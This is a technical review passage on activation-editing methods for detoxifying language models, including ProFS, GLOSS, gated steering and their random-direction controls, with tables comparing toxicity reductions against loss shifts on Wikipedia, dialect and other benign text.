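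The overlap also depends on the model's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a concept that is rare in training tends to share its direction with more common, unrelated ones. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of toxic posts. They then steered attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. Without 4chan posts in training, the strongest edit lowered the toxicity score on one test to 19.8 and raised loss on web text by 0.28 nats. With 10% 4chan posts, the weakest edit lowered the score to 16.3 and raised the loss by only 0.03 nats.

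This supports their argument, but at the strongest setting the model trained on 4chan lost more (0.61 nats). It needed a weaker edit for the same reduction in toxicity, but edits of equal strength did not always harm it less.

### Sorting documents into groups

To find out whether an edit does more harm to text that uses the toxic direction, an evaluator can sort benign documents by their component along it. Dixon and colleagues use a similar score to select texts for building a direction: they project each text's activation onto the difference between two averages, which requires only running the model. For a document $d$ with $n_d$ tokens, two averages are useful:

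$$m_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_i v^\top(h_{d,i} - \mu), \qquad q_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_i (v^\top h_{d,i})^2$$

The first, $m_d$, measures how far the document lies towards the toxic end compared with average benign text. The second, $q_d$, is the mean squared displacement that projection would cause. The two can rank documents very differently. If benign text averages zero along the direction and half of a document's tokens are at +3 and half at −3, then $m_d$ is 0 but $q_d$ is 9.

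For projection, $q_d$ is better for grouping because the second-order effect depends on it. Mean-preserving projection requires subtracting $\mu$ from $h_{d,i}$ before squaring. Addition moves every document by the same amount, so only $m_d$ is useful. The first-order effect of addition may still differ between groups. When the OpenAI researchers added the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o's activations, the loss fell on all their datasets of deliberately incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice.

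The evaluator should compute these scores with the unedited model and fix the groups before looking at loss shifts. If 400 documents are split into five groups of 80 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, as before, each group's average has a standard error of 0.0056 nats. A difference of 0.02 nats between the top and bottom groups would then be about 2.5 times its standard error. It's worth separating textbooks from novels within each group, since documents with large components may also differ in genre or length.

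Removing a large component may not change the loss much, since the later layers may not be sensitive to the change. Dixon and colleagues also ranked texts by estimated influence, which takes gradients and curvature into account, and found that this ranking contained information that the projections did not.

Another option is to sort documents by a toxicity classifier's score. This gives the same groups for every model and doesn't depend on the accuracy of the toxic direction. The most informative documents may be those with a low toxicity score but a large component along that direction, because the edit strongly affects them even though the classifier scores them as benign.

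Toxicity classifiers trained on modern web text work poorly on old books. Arnett and colleagues found that one such classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". In one collection of historical newspapers, a word that often appears on lists of banned terms always meant a female dog or other animal. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon, on public-domain passages. Celadon may in turn work poorly on web text, according to *Common Corpus* (2025).

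Document length can also distort the groups. *What's In My Big Data?* counts a document as toxic if a classifier flags any of its sentences. A classifier that wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 will mislabel about 2% of 20-sentence web pages and over 99% of 5,000-sentence novels. Scoring passages of equal length avoids this. *Paloma* (2023), a perplexity benchmark divided by domain, warns that differences in loss between toxic forums are probably due more to extremely short or long contexts than to kinds of toxicity.

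### An early grouped test

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reported loss separately for benign and toxic documents, but they filtered the training data instead of editing activations. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained others from scratch on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a chosen Perspective API threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They then measured loss in nats per token on held-out C4 documents, grouped by toxicity score, and on WikiText-103.

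| Test text | No filter | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic C4 documents (score below 0.1) | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| Most toxic C4 documents (score 0.5 or above) | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.52 |
| WikiText-103 | 2.87 | 2.93 | 3.14 |

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 nats (7%) on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 nats (34%) on the most toxic. An average over the whole corpus would barely reflect the larger rise. About 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so a rise of 0.9 nats on them adds about 0.005 nats to that average.

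Loss rose by 0.27 nats on WikiText-103, more than it did on the least toxic web documents. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel using the rest of the passage.

The sizes of these effects don't apply to activation edits. The filtered models were trained without most toxic documents and on fewer documents of every kind, whereas an activation edit changes a model that has already been trained on all of its data. The same design can still be used to study activation edits, because a loss shift can be measured between any two models on the same text, whatever caused them to differ.

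### Dialects and text about minority groups

Detoxification can make a model much worse at predicting the language of particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several methods on GPT-2 medium using human-written tweets. One method, PPLM, repeatedly adjusts the model's activations using the gradient of a toxicity classifier rather than a fixed direction.

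PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 (a loss increase of 0.74 nats) on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. It multiplied perplexity by 4.3 (1.46 nats) on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Perplexity also rose more on non-toxic tweets in African American English than on equivalents in White-aligned English. The paired tweets had the same meaning, so differences in subject can't explain the gap. Part of the overall rise probably came from training the detoxification methods on online comments and testing them on tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

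They trace the uneven damage to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups become associated with the toxic label. A difference of averages computed from such labels would contain the same associations.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering. Before filtering, the loss was higher on tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77 nats), and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups they compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest rise after it, so a low initial loss doesn't mean that an intervention will leave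 a group's text unaffected.

Toxicity detectors are biased against African American English, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also describes, and this bias can hide this damage. When Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model continue tweets, Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to the continuations of African American English prompts, while human raters found little difference. Sorting documents by such scores could put harmless dialect text in the toxic group, where evaluators could mistake a rise in loss for success.

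Later work on activation edits often checks for harm using Wikipedia text, which can't reveal harm to dialects. It remains unclear whether removing a fixed toxic direction has effects as uneven as PPLM's. There is evidence that dialect itself corresponds to a direction. To address dialect bias rather than toxicity, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) computed a dialect direction by subtracting the average activation on Standard American English from that on African American English, using 7,000 pairs of texts. Adding this direction at four layers made six models more likely to continue African American English in the same dialect and largely preserved their fluency in Standard American English.

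A developer can compute the same dialect direction and compare it with the toxic one. Projecting out the toxic direction would remove more of the average difference between the dialects the closer the two directions are to parallel. The new paper's corpus, REAL-AAE, also allows a direct test of the loss because it pairs 17,479 tweets with Standard English versions. An evaluator can subtract the change in loss on one version from the change on the other. However, a machine wrote the Standard English versions, so part of the result may reflect differences between human and machine writing.

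A small difference in loss doesn't rule out bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for a filter that rejects toxic outputs. If the filter accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of the model's outputs, it raises the loss on a document of $n$ tokens by at most $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$ per token. A filter that accepts one output in 100 could therefore block nearly all text about a particular group and still raise the loss on a 1,000-token document by at most 0.005 nats per token. This limit doesn't apply to activation edits, but the example is a good reason to also read what the edited model writes about different groups.

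### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Xu and colleagues treat higher perplexity on toxic tweets as a sign that detoxification works. This makes sense if the only aim is to stop the model from writing such text, since higher perplexity means the model is less likely to write those particular tweets. But the model uses the same activations to process a user's message, and it must still understand toxic language to moderate comments, translate court records or help a historian.

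If a test corpus contains toxic text, part of a rise in loss may show that the edit is working as intended. Li and colleagues measured loss on OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data and the source of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Welbl and colleagues cite a figure of about 4.3% for the share of toxic documents in GPT-2's training data. If OpenWebText has a similar share, and loss rose by 1 nat more on its toxic documents than on the rest, they would add about 0.04 nats to the average increase. That is more than the entire 0.03-nat shift from Li and colleagues' weakest edit to the model trained without 4chan posts, but small compared with the 0.28 nats from their strongest.

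Reducing a model's exposure to toxic text during training seems to weaken its ability to recognise such text. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were worse at identifying toxic text, even after further training on that task. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on their models' activations, and its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter.

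Different activation edits can affect toxicity recognition differently. In the earlier example, benign text averaged 6 along the toxic direction and toxic text averaged 9. Adding −3 to both preserves the difference but moves toxic text to 6, the average for benign text in the activations the later layers were trained on. Projection removes the difference along that direction. The model may still recognise toxicity from other directions, or from unedited activations that later layers use.

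Shaik and colleagues try to preserve the model's ability to recognize toxicity by editing only the matrix that converts the last activation into token probabilities. They split this matrix into orthogonal directions, find those on which toxic and non-toxic activations differ most, and weaken them. For the same input, all activations before this matrix stay the same, so a probe on them would detect toxicity as well as before. But the edit can still affect written answers such as "this comment is abusive", because the model uses the edited matrix to produce them. Their main results cover toxicity and Wikipedia perplexity but not the accuracy of such answers.

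Two loss measurements help separate intended effects from damage. The first scores offensive words separately from the rest of a document. If the loss rises by 6 nats on each of five slurs in a 500-token document and by 0.02 on each of the other 495 tokens, the average rises by 0.08, and three quarters of that comes from the slurs. The second gives the model a toxic message as context and measures the loss only on a human moderator's reply. A rise in this loss is damage, because the edited model has become worse at predicting an appropriate response. A developer whose product handles toxic text should also have the original and edited models classify labelled comments and compare their answers item by item.

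### A recommended set

A small set of corpora can cover most of these cases:

- **WikiText-103 test articles and recent Wikipedia articles.** The first allow comparison with published results. The second show whether those results depend on text that the model has memorised.
- **Chapters from open textbooks in contrasting subjects.** Algebra and physics probably use a toxic direction very little, while anatomy and the history of slavery or war may use it more. All of them test facts and technical terms.
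- **Long excerpts from many public-domain novels.** These test style and distant context. Scoring dialogue and narration separately shows whether the edit mainly affects characters' speech.
- **Tweets in African American English with matched Standard English versions, and sentences about different demographic groups.** These can reveal uneven damage that the other texts would miss.
- **Labelled toxic comments, some with moderators' replies.** These test whether the model still understands toxic language, and their results should stay out of the benign average.

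## What studies of toxicity removal report

In published studies, removing toxic directions usually lowers a model's toxicity score by a third to a half and raises its loss on Wikipedia text by 0.05 to 0.2 nats per token, equivalent to an increase of about 5% to 22% in perplexity. The increase in loss varies with the model, the layers and the accuracy of the toxic directions, and two groups that tested the same edit measured increases that differ by a factor of two. Few studies measure the loss on other benign text.

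### Early results and a rerun

In 2024, Suau and colleagues reported that AurA, which reduces the activations of neurons that detect toxic text, made models up to 2.2 times less toxic while raising perplexity by 0.72. That increase adds 0.11 nats per token to the loss of a model with a starting perplexity of 6, and 0.035 nats if the starting perplexity is 20.

Two studies from 2025 look for more specific directions. *Breaking Bad Tokens* finds toxic features with a sparse autoencoder and steers the model away from them. Stronger edits made GPT-2 Small noticeably less fluent, but scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. *DAPI* trains a separate probe vector for each category of toxicity, subtracts the one that best fits the current context, and reports almost no change in fluency. Fluency usually describes text the model writes, so both results are weak evidence about the model's loss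 on existing text, such as a textbook.

Uppaal and colleagues measured this directly with ProFS, a method that removes a separate toxic subspace from the feed-forward weights of each edited layer. On GPT-2 medium, ProFS used 500 pairs of sentences and lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%. It also raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 29.7 to 32.5, which is an increase in loss of 0.09 nats. DPO training on 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity only to 36.4% but raised loss by just 0.005 nats. ProFS therefore reduced toxicity by nearly twice as much as DPO and increased loss by about 17 times as much.

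When GPT-2 XL scored the edited model's own writing, perplexity rose by only 0.03 nats. This figure measures fluency, so it doesn't contradict the larger one.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released, and reports larger increases in loss than *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025). ProFS raised the loss by 0.15 nats on Mistral-7B and 0.18 on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.065 and 0.093 in *GloSS over Toxicity*. Both papers used a validation split of WikiText, and both found that ProFS lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity by about 30%. Their unedited Mistral models have slightly different perplexities (7.71 and 7.49), so something in the set-up differs, perhaps the way they split the text into windows. Developers should therefore expect a published figure for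 the increase in loss to be off by a factor of two.

The rerun gave worse results for the method of Shaik and colleagues, which weakens directions in the matrix that converts the last activation into token probabilities. The method raised the loss by 0.41 nats on Mistral-7B and by 0.65 nats on GPT-J, where toxicity fell only from 50.9% to 44.8%.

Singh and colleagues also propose their own edit. They compute the gradient of each toxic token's log-probability with respect to the last layer's activation, find the directions that account for most of these gradients, and remove half of the activation's component along them. Toxicity on Mistral-7B fell from 50.4% to 31.4%. In their conclusion, they write that the reductions came "without increasing perplexity", but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19, or 0.18 nats.

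Removing a toxic subspace can also lower the loss. Duan and colleagues report that ProFS reduced OPT-6.7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.67 to 13.83, a fall of 0.06 nats in loss. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion can be negative here because Wikipedia is only one part of the training distribution. The edit hardly reduced toxicity, which went from 0.465 to 0.435.

### GLOSS on six models

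The GLOSS method pools toxic directions from all layers into one subspace. Duan and colleagues (2026) applied it to six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 sentence pairs for each. They had the models continue the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the first 10 tokens of each continuation with Detoxify. They used WikiText for benign text.

On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 11.38, a loss increase of 0.07 nats. ProFS lowered toxicity only to 0.317 and raised perplexity to 12.47, a loss increase of 0.16 nats. On about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, which are longer and elicit more toxic text, GLOSS lowered toxicity from 0.614 to 0.134.

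The table gives the results for all six models, with the paper's perplexities converted to loss shifts. The "random" columns show the effect of removing an equal number of random directions instead.

| Model | Directions removed | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, GLOSS | Toxicity, random | Loss shift, GLOSS | Loss shift, ProFS | Loss shift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 0.471 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 0.169 | 0.213 | 0.184 |
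| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 0.469 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 0.453 | 0.283 | 0.458 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.117 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7 | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 0.139 | 0.177 | 0.258 |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 0.097 | 0.174 | 0.109 |

GLOSS had lower toxicity and loss than ProFS in every model. Its advantage in loss was much smaller in the 2025 preprint by Duan and colleagues, which covered older models. Perplexity on Mistral-7B was 7.95 for GLOSS and 7.99 for ProFS, and ProFS had the lower perplexity on OPT-6.7B.

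DPO is a closer competitor to GLOSS than the paper's summary suggests. In all six models, DPO left toxicity higher than GLOSS did but perplexity lower. On Llama3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity to 0.275 and raised loss by 0.10 nats, while GLOSS lowered toxicity to 0.245 and raised loss by 0.14 nats. On Gemma2-9B, DPO lowered toxicity to 0.291, and perplexity fell from 15.76 to 15.16. To find out which method is more efficient, one would have to weaken GLOSS until the two matched on toxicity and then compare their losses.

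The paper also measures general ability in two ways, using text that the models write. "Fluency" measures how varied the word sequences are, and "consistency" measures how closely an answer's vocabulary matches a Wikipedia article on the same subject. On Qwen3-14B, consistency fell from 0.486 to 0.378, the largest fall among the six models, even though that model had the smallest loss shift. What a model writes about Wikipedia's subjects can therefore change substantially even when its loss on Wikipedia text shifts little.

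### What removing random directions shows

Random removal left toxicity within 0.014 of its original value in every model, although it raised the loss more than GLOSS did in all six. This is good evidence that GLOSS's directions are related to toxicity. It also counts against the idea that GLOSS lowers toxicity by disrupting the model in general, because random removal would then have lowered it too.

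The control is less informative about benign text. If removing random and toxic subspaces harmed performance on benign text equally, and each model were an independent trial, GLOSS would do less harm in all six models only about 1.6% of the time. But Duan and colleagues chose GLOSS's settings separately for each model, including the first layer to edit, and did no separate tuning for random removal. They built each random subspace at right angles to the toxic one, with the same number of directions, but did not match how far the two edits move the activations.

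In some models, removing random directions raised perplexity by a surprising amount. Removing 8 uniformly random directions out of 4,096 would delete on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length, yet Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose 30%, from 10.60 to 13.83. This may be because the edit on this model starts at layer 6, earlier than in the other five, and early layers tend to be more sensitive. But random removal raised perplexity almost as much in Llama3.1-8B, where the edit starts at layer 15. The paper doesn't report how the researchers drew the random directions or how many sets they tried, so it is hard to tell whether these increases are typical.

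GLOSS and random removal gave nearly the same perplexity on Qwen3-14B (10.14 and 10.32) and on Gemma2-9B (17.37 and 17.57). Gaps this small are probably within the noise. Rebuilding GLOSS for Qwen3-14B with 2,000 pairs instead of 500 raised perplexity from 10.14 to 11.46 and left toxicity almost unchanged. Using a different sample of sentences therefore moved perplexity by 1.32 points, about seven times the gap between removing the toxic subspace and removing a random one on that model.

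The comparison might also come out differently on other text. A toxic subspace, unlike a random one, probably overlaps with informal speech, anger and sex, which are rarer in Wikipedia articles than in novels or tweets. GLOSS could therefore harm performance less than random removal on encyclopedia text but more on dialogue. Repeating the control on fiction, with many random subspaces matched for displacement, would test this.

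### An output check with no visible cost

Self-Examination, one of the baselines in the 2026 paper, matched GLOSS on toxicity with almost no increase in perplexity. In this method, the model scores its own output for harm. If the score exceeds 0.5, the model generates a new response, up to three times, and then refuses to answer. On Qwen3-8B, Self-Examination had a toxicity of 0.243 and a perplexity of 10.62, compared with 0.253 and 11.38 for GLOSS. Self-Reminder, which puts a safety instruction before the prompt, had the same perplexity as Self-Examination but lowered toxicity only to 0.343.

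Perplexity on a fixed text can't measure the drawbacks of Self-Examination, because the model generates no output to check while it processes the Wikipedia article. Self-Examination leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the difference of 0.02 must come from some other detail of the measurement. The drawbacks are the extra computation for checks and retries, and any refusals of harmless requests. Refusals presumably also improve the toxicity score, since they contain nothing toxic.

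Evaluators also can't detect any drop in performance from Self-Reminder unless they put the safety instruction in front of the Wikipedia text. Even then, the loss would measure only whether the instruction makes encyclopedia prose harder to predict, not whether the model now avoids a student's question about slavery or anatomy.

The two measures based on generated text, fluency and consistency, can detect such side effects, at least on the subjects they cover. On Qwen3-8B, Self-Examination left both almost unchanged, at 5.414 and 0.435, so its output check seldom interfered with text on encyclopedic subjects. GLOSS lowered them slightly, to 5.351 and 0.417. This is some evidence that the output check degrades benign text less than GLOSS does on such subjects, though it requires extra computation. A fairer comparison would count unjustified refusals on benign prompts and correct answers on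 GSM8K for both methods.

### Which layers to edit

Editing early layers can severely damage a model. A change in an early layer passes through every later one. In the 2025 preprint, Duan and colleagues projected the feed-forward weights of Mistral-7B from a chosen layer through the last. Perplexity rose from 7.49 in the unedited model to 9.7 when the edit started at layer 3, and to 231.7 when it started at layer 2.

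Uppaal and colleagues tried ProFS on different blocks of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity | Loss shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.70 | – |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.25 | 0.443 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.41 | 0.257 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.06 | 0.012 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.37 | 0.022 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.50 | 0.090 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic and worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing the higher layers lowers toxicity while preserving perplexity, and they use layers 15–24 for their main result. But in their figures, editing layers 10–20 instead gives three quarters of the fall in toxicity with a quarter of the loss shift, so a developer who cares about benign text might well prefer those layers.

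Token lists suggest why removing directions from the last layers harms performance on benign text. The top "toxic" directions that Duan and colleagues extracted from the last layers of GPT-2 promote single letters and words such as "and" and "the", which are necessary in all English text. As in Qwen3, these directions are not toxic. ProFS also extracts its directions layer by layer, so in the last layers it may be removing directions that have little to do with toxicity.

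In contrast, Singh and colleagues found that their gradient-based edit of Mistral-7B worked best at the last layer. Editing early and middle layers changed toxicity very little. Their directions come from the model's sensitivity to toxic tokens at the last layer, so they are less likely to pick up common words there. But spreading smaller corrections over several layers raised the loss by 0.10 nats, compared with 0.18 for the last-layer edit, and gave nearly the same toxicity (32.7% compared with 31.4%). This fits the Taylor expansion, in which the loss grows with the square of the displacement, because several small displacements have a smaller sum of squares than one large displacement of the same total length.

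### Size, accuracy and strength

Across models, the number of directions removed is a poor predictor of how much performance on benign text declines. In the 2025 preprint, GLOSS removed 45 directions from Mistral-7B and raised the loss by 0.06 nats. It removed only 5 from GPT-J, which has activations of the same size, and raised the loss by 0.09 nats. Models differ in how much they use the removed directions on Wikipedia text and in how sensitive their later layers are. Within one model, the number of directions does matter. Duan and colleagues found that removing more directions from Qwen3-14B lowered toxicity further and raised perplexity.

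The accuracy of the directions seems to matter more. GLOSS filters candidate directions with a bad-word list. Without the list, the loss shift on Qwen3-8B was 0.36 nats instead of 0.07, and toxicity was 0.298 instead of 0.253. Removing the unfiltered subspace shifted the loss even more than removing the random one, possibly because errors in the estimate tilt the subspace towards directions the model uses heavily for ordinary text.

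Small samples have a similar effect. With 50 pairs of sentences instead of 500, GLOSS raised Qwen3-8B's loss by 0.22 nats and lowered toxicity only from 0.452 to 0.428. The increase in loss was three times as large as with 500 pairs, and the reduction in toxicity was about an eighth as large. ProFS did better with little data but showed the same pattern. With five pairs, it reduced GPT-2's toxicity a third as much as with 500, but shifted its loss more than half as much. Collecting a few hundred more pairs takes little effort in return for a better trade-off between toxicity and loss.

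A developer who compared models by toxicity score alone could choose a broken one. The clearest example is the version of ProFS that also removes the average non-toxic activation and so produces nonsense. Uppaal and colleagues measured its toxicity at 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the proper version, but its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 94.9, a loss shift of 1.16 nats.

The right edit strength also differs between models. On Mistral-7B, Singh and colleagues varied the share of the toxic component that their edit removes. Toxicity fell steadily as the share grew, while perplexity stayed near its original value up to a share of about 0.7 and then rose sharply. They chose 0.5. The threshold may be different for other models, since in *UniDetox* (2025) the same steering strength raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 52.35 but had a comparatively mild effect on LLaMA2-7B.

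Some of the directions that GLOSS removes promote words that also appear in benign text. One direction removed from GPT-J promotes "males", "Males" and "Females" alongside sexual terms, and one removed from Mistral-7B promotes "actor" and "biological". A model could easily use such directions when processing a biology textbook. For Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, the 2026 paper prints the same token lists that the 2025 preprint gave for OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B. This is probably a copying error, so it isn't known which words the directions removed from those two models promote.

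### Accuracy on short questions

Some studies also test knowledge and common sense. Uppaal and colleagues used seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school science questions (ARC) and questions about what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). On Mistral-SFT, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, ProFS changed the average score by less than 0.6 points. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 64.2 to 63.2. (The paper lists 63.6, but its seven scores average 63.2.) The largest fall was on WinoGrande, from 74.0 to 71.0. Each of those two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it is unclear whether the fall is real without comparing the two models question by question.

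Singh and colleagues ran the same seven tasks, so their results show how loss and accuracy moved together on Mistral-7B:

| Edit | Loss shift on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.6% |
| ProFS | 0.148 | 70.1% |
| Gradient-based projection | 0.176 | 70.0% |
| Editing the output matrix | 0.409 | 66.3% |

Accuracy did not fall when the loss shifted by up to 0.18 nats, and dropped only when the loss rose by 0.41 nats. This does not prove that smaller shifts are harmless, because the seven tasks only require the model to choose between given answers, an ability that Wang and Bagci found to be more robust than writing them. Unlike GSM8K, none of the tasks requires several steps of written reasoning.

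A little evidence suggests that edited models still understand toxic language. Uppaal and colleagues print two answers from a Mistral-7B model edited with ProFS. One gives the history of a swear word, and the other explains why slurs offend people. Both answers are relevant and fluent, but two chosen examples are weaker evidence than a test with labelled comments would be.

### What each study measured on benign text

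| Edit | What the researchers measured | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AurA (2024) | Perplexity on Wikipedia; common-sense questions | Perplexity up by 0.72 |
| ProFS (2025) | Perplexity on WikiText-2; perplexity of the model's own text; seven short-answer tasks | 0.09 nats on GPT-2 medium; up to 0.18 in the rerun |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (2025) | Fluency; standard benchmarks | Noticeable loss of fluency on GPT-2 Small; benchmarks stable |
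| DAPI (2025) | Fluency | Almost none |
| GLOSS (2025 and 2026) | Perplexity on WikiText; variety of the model's own text and its similarity to Wikipedia | 0.05 to 0.17 nats on the six models of 2026 |
| Gradient-based projection (2026) | Perplexity on WikiText; seven short-answer tasks | 0.14 to 0.31 nats on three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters |

Almost all the evidence on loss comes from Wikipedia text. *Meow2X* (2026) measured perplexity only on toxicity datasets, where a rise may mean that the edit is working.

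For ProFS, even the Wikipedia result may be too favourable. Uppaal and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2, the same corpus from which they took the non-toxic half of their sentence pairs. The method protects the average activation on those sentences, so it may protect WikiText better than a novel or a maths problem, whose average activation could point in a different direction.

A preliminary literature search found no study that reports the loss shift on both GSM8K solutions and textbooks. The published figures therefore don't show whether removing a toxic direction raises loss more on one than on the other, or how either increase compares with the increase on Wikipedia.

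## Edits designed to spare benign text

A fixed projection affects benign text because it edits the activations of every token in the same way. Researchers have tried to avoid this by editing only when the text seems to need it, by designing edits that have no effect on benign activations, and by looking for less damaging ways to move activations to the same target. They developed several of these methods to make models refuse harmful requests or answer honestly, so only some of the results concern toxicity, and few measure loss on benign text.

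### Editing only when a gate opens

A gate multiplies an edit's displacement $\delta$ by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the input:

$$h' = h + \gamma(h)\,\delta$$

If the gate value $\gamma$ is 0.1 on a benign token, the displacement shrinks to a tenth of its full size and its second-order effect on the loss to a hundredth. But if the gate is closed on 95% of benign tokens and fully open on the other 5%, those 5% still receive the full edit and its full effect on the loss.

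*Conditional steering* makes one yes-or-no decision for a whole reply. In the method CAST, the gate compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector $c$ and opens if their cosine similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, for example

$$\gamma = 1 \ \text{ if } \cos(h, c) < \theta, \qquad \gamma = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

CAST's effect on toxicity depends heavily on the model. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST cut toxicity from 29.4% to 11.1% and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but it raised loss on Wikipedia sentences by 0.04 nats. On Gemma 2 2B, the gate seldom opened, and toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%.

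*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse failure when CAST adds a vector that makes a model refuse. Accuracy on GSM8K and on the competition problems of MATH fell to zero in all three models tested. A plot of the similarities for Llama-3.1-8B shows most of the maths problems on the side of the threshold meant for harmful prompts, so the model refused to solve them.

XSTest, a standard test for unjustified refusals, would have missed this collapse. It contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and Llama with CAST still answered 90.0% of them, compared with 92.4% without it. The gate failed on maths prompts, which contain no alarming words, so only a direct test on maths revealed the problem. CAST didn't lower Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score in the toxicity experiments, so the collapse probably reflects how this particular threshold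 was fitted. A developer who fits another threshold can't assume it will be safe.

**Sliding gates.** Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) replaces the single decision with a separate strength for each token and layer:

$$\gamma_\ell(h) = \sigma(\theta_\ell^\top h + b_\ell)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\theta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the weights of a classifier for layer $\ell$. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each classifier on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, using each sentence's average activation reduced to five principal components. The classifier's output sets the strength of the edit, which can be of almost any kind. Each classifier's input already includes the edits made at earlier layers, so the edit is weaker once those layers have moved a token away from the toxic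 side.

They generated text from a separate set of toxic prompts and measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each method, they then picked the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows the results for adding a difference of averages, with perplexities converted to loss shifts.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, addition | Toxicity, addition with DSAS | Loss shift, addition | Loss shift, addition with DSAS |
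|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 0.047 | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 0.042 | 0.033 |

The gate improved both measures in all three models but changed MMLU accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On Gemma, MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.8% even though the loss on Wikipedia did not rise, which is another reason not to rely on a single benign test.

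A gate also matters less when the edit already does little harm to benign text. LinEAS rescales and shifts each coordinate of an activation, using settings trained through the whole model. At its standard strength and without a gate, it lowered the toxicity of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 12.4% and raised perplexity only from 13.65 to 13.68, a loss increase of 0.002 nats. Adding DSAS at twice the strength gave the same toxicity and nearly the same perplexity, 13.67. The gate's only visible benefit was on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.6%, close to the unedited model's 60.8%.

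The gate's classifiers were right on 76% to 80% of 600 labelled comments not used in training. They were less accurate on individual tokens. Within toxic posts, a token that human annotators had marked as toxic received a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gate therefore weakens the edit on most benign text without switching it off.

If a classifier learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5, and the edit applies everywhere at half strength. This failure is fairly safe unless the developer has raised the strength. Developers who use DSAS usually do raise it, because the vector added to the activations comes from sentence averages, which mix toxic words with neutral ones and so understate the gap between them. On Gemma, the gap between tokens the classifiers rated as toxic and those they rated as non-toxic was 2.84 times the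 gap between sentence averages.

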